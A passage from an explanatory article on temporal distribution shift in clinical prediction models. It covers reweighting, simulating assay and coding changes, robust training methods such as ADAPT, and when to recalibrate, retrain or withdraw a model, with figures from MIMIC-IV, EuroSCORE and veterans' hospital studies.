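Reweighting assumes that sensitivity within each group stays the same. If it also falls from 0.75 to 0.65 among older patients, perhaps because the new unit admits people in their nineties with less typical symptoms, overall sensitivity will be 0.725. Reweighting also cannot estimate sensitivity for groups missing from the old data.

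The patient groups used to make a forecast may not capture what has changed. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 in MIMIC-IV and tested them on patients from 2017–2019. For sepsis, sensitivity fell from 65% to 57% and specificity from 72% to 64%, which means about one more missed case and seven more false alarms per 100 patients. The average age rose only from 62 to 63, so reweighting by age would have forecast almost no change. The share of patients recorded as White fell from 75% to 62%. If their share of sepsis cases fell by as much, the model's sensitivity would have to be about 60 percentage points higher for White patients than for others to explain the drop in sensitivity.

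A similar forecast for deaths after heart surgery would have gone in the wrong direction. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts these deaths, performed in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% because patients had more risk factors, so a forecast made by reweighting would have shown mortality rising by about a third. Mortality actually fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, presumably because care had improved. By the end, the model predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred.

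### Simulating a change before it happens

When a change in measurement is planned, developers can measure the same patients both ways. Of the hospital's 200 stored samples, 60 were positive on the old assay and 80 on the new one. The model's average predicted risk is 15.5% with the old results and 19% with the new ones. Developers can see this increase before the switch, without any new outcomes.

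Developers can also estimate the new risk for a positive patient. It is 31% if the 20 patients who are positive only on the new assay have the usual 5% risk of a negative patient. The 5% is an assumption, because patients with slightly raised levels might have a higher risk than other negative patients. When diagnosis codes change, staff could similarly code a sample of admissions in both the old and new editions.

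Developers have no such direct comparison for a new treatment, so they have to alter the outcomes in the old data. In the marker example, the model predicts 63% too many deaths if the treatment halves mortality among all positive patients. But the treatment may have a smaller effect in ordinary care than in a trial. If only half of the positive patients receive it, the excess falls to 24%. Developers can try several plausible values to see whether the hospital would need to respond in every case or only if the treatment is widely used.

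### Training for shifts in advance

In their 2022 study, Guo and colleagues tested several methods of training a model to withstand change, which could spare developers from having to forecast its effect. None was consistently better than ordinary training on the same years, 2008–2016. Some of the methods trained a neural network to rely on patterns that were the same in every period, and one gave extra weight to the periods with the largest errors. For sepsis in 2017–2019, a representative method had a sensitivity of 75%, compared with 76% for ordinary training, and both had a specificity of 68%. Adding more recent data helped more, since ordinary training on 2008–2010 alone gave a sensitivity of only 57% and a specificity of 64%.

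Later results are more encouraging. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, trained a large network to predict the next day's codes in Stanford patients' records, then used its representations to predict outcomes such as a long hospital stay. In tasks where performance declined, AUROC fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% for a simple model based on which codes were present. However, the simple model's performance declined less for readmission, and the network's calibration was sometimes worse.

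*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses past shifts to model possible future ones. Its method, ADAPT, fits a separate model to each year's data and uses weighted mixtures of these models to represent possible futures. It discards mixtures that predict current patients' outcomes poorly, then searches for the model with the best worst-case performance across the remaining futures.

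The test used records from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, covering both the ICD change and the pandemic. The model predicted whether a patient would attempt suicide within a year. The last column shows the share of the model's AUROC above 0.5 that is lost when the model is eight years old.

| Training | AUROC in the training year | AUROC in 2020, averaged over earlier training years | Loss after eight years |
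|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 7.7% |
| All years so far | 0.800 | 0.846 | 12.1% |
| Latest year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | over 17% |

An ordinary worst-case method had the lowest average AUROC in 2020, at 0.808, because it was too cautious. This fits the disappointing results of 2022. ADAPT also did best on 2020 patients at Duke University's hospitals, with an average AUROC of 0.800. The comparison measured only AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the predicted risks remained accurate. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that ADAPT assumes future changes will resemble past ones, and that an unprecedented change, such as a new pandemic, would require other measures.

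### Recalibrate, retrain or withdraw?

When a model's performance declines, calibration often worsens first. The nine-year study mentioned earlier, *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017), followed seven models trained on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals. Over the following years, the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The models maintained AUROCs of roughly 0.75 but increasingly overpredicted risk, which was strongly linked to the falling incidence. The random forest and neural network drifted less than the regression models. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) found broadly the same pattern for death within 30 days.

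*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) found 15 clinical studies that had tried to correct for shifts over time. All 11 studies that examined calibration reported that it had worsened, but only three of the 12 that examined discrimination (the ability to rank patients) reported a decline. All three used data from Beth Israel Deaconess.

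Recalibration corrects the predicted risks and leaves the rest of the model alone. The usual form is

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds,

where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a predicted risk p. Only a and b have to be estimated. If the fall in kidney injury from 7.7% to 6.2% had been a pure prior shift, for example, b would be 1 and the correction would multiply every patient's odds by 0.79. A predicted risk of 20% would become 16.5%. As long as b is positive, the order of the patients stays the same, so recalibration can't improve the AUROC.

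Retraining estimates all the model's parameters again, so the model can learn new relationships between inputs and outcomes, but it needs far more labels than recalibration. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* found that retraining on 250 people lowered the AUROC by about 0.04, because a typical sample of that size contained only 19 to 27 people who had attempted suicide. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, retraining never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data to match it.

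Frequent retraining can be better than leaving a model unchanged. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, weekly retraining gave a Brier score of 0.113, compared with 0.123 for a model that was never updated. These figures compare retraining schedules, so they don't show whether recalibration would have been enough.

Using only recent data avoids learning from outdated records but reduces the sample size. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a COVID-19 survival model whose developers chose a moving window of 2,000 patients as a compromise. In the Mass General Brigham study, models trained on the latest year alone were less accurate from the start and declined faster than models trained on all years. The adolescent survey study also found no reliable benefit from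 training on the most recent survey. Discarding old data makes more sense when they are wrong, as in the simulated diabetes records with faulty early diagnoses.

Withdrawal is the only one of these responses that needs no new labels. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alert within weeks of its first COVID-19 patient, long before anyone could have retrained the model. A hospital can also plan a temporary withdrawal, for instance while it replaces its record system. Withdrawal does less harm when clinicians manage well without the model, but none of the studies above compared it with updating.

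| Response | Best suited to | New labels needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Risks that are too high or too low, with ranking intact | Few | Can't improve ranking |
| Retraining on all data | A changed relation between inputs and outcome | Many | Old patterns may dilute new ones |
| Retraining on recent data | Old records that are wrong or no longer comparable | Many | Small samples make the model unstable |
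| Withdrawal | A sudden or severe change that nobody can yet correct | None | Patients lose any benefit of the model |

*Learning from drops* gives similar advice on when to recalibrate a model and when to revise it more fully. The 2021 review found no standard way to match a response to a type of shift, and none has emerged since.

Sometimes it's best not to update a model. In a simulation with a constant rate of events, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that updating made calibration slightly worse than leaving the model alone. Each update adds some random error, so updating is worthwhile only if it corrects a larger error.

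Updating a model can also help some patients more than others. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed models that predicted complications after surgery at US veterans' hospitals from 2014 to 2023, using data from 1.7 million operations. A monitoring program recalibrated the models whenever their calibration worsened, which happened twice for death, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission. This stabilised calibration but restored accuracy only for readmission. The pneumonia model had lost more accuracy for Black patients than for White patients, and recalibrating it improved accuracy for both groups without closing the gap. It also helped men, who had 91% of the operations, more than women. Developers therefore need to repeat the subgroup tests after an update.

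### Setting thresholds before deployment

Developers should decide in advance which result will trigger which response, because it's easy to explain away a poor result once a model is in use. Suppose the hospital checks the model on its 1,000 monthly admissions and plans to recalibrate if it predicts over 20% more deaths than occur. If nothing has changed, chance alone will cause this in fewer than one month in 100. After the switch to the new assay, the model predicts 23% too many deaths on average, so a given month has about a 60% chance of triggering recalibration. A lower threshold would detect the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

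For a documented change, the plan can require developers to calculate new risk estimates from the stored samples on the day of the switch, without waiting for the threshold, and to check them against actual deaths three months later. The plan should also set a minimum sensitivity for each important group and name someone with authority to turn the model off.

Monitoring a model can be a better guide to when to update it than a fixed schedule. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a monitoring system that Davis and colleagues built for a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, the system led to one retraining and two recalibrations. These updates kept the model better calibrated than the original, which overpredicted risk.

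### Does documentation improve anticipation?

None of these studies tested whether documentation itself helps developers anticipate a loss of performance. In the MIMIC-IV study, the researchers already knew about the ICD change and did not compare their forecasts with those of people unaware of it.

The closest evidence comes from Nestor and colleagues' work on the older Boston records. Their models lost much less performance once experts had combined codes that meant the same thing in the two record systems. Good documentation could supply that kind of knowledge, but the study tested the experts' grouping of the codes. A note that the system changed in 2008 might not have been enough.

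To test directly whether documenting shifts helps, organisers could give several teams the same dataset and give half of the teams a list of known and expected shifts. Each team would build a model and forecast its performance on data from later years, which the organisers had withheld. If the documentation helped, the teams that had it would make more accurate forecasts or build models that stayed accurate for longer.
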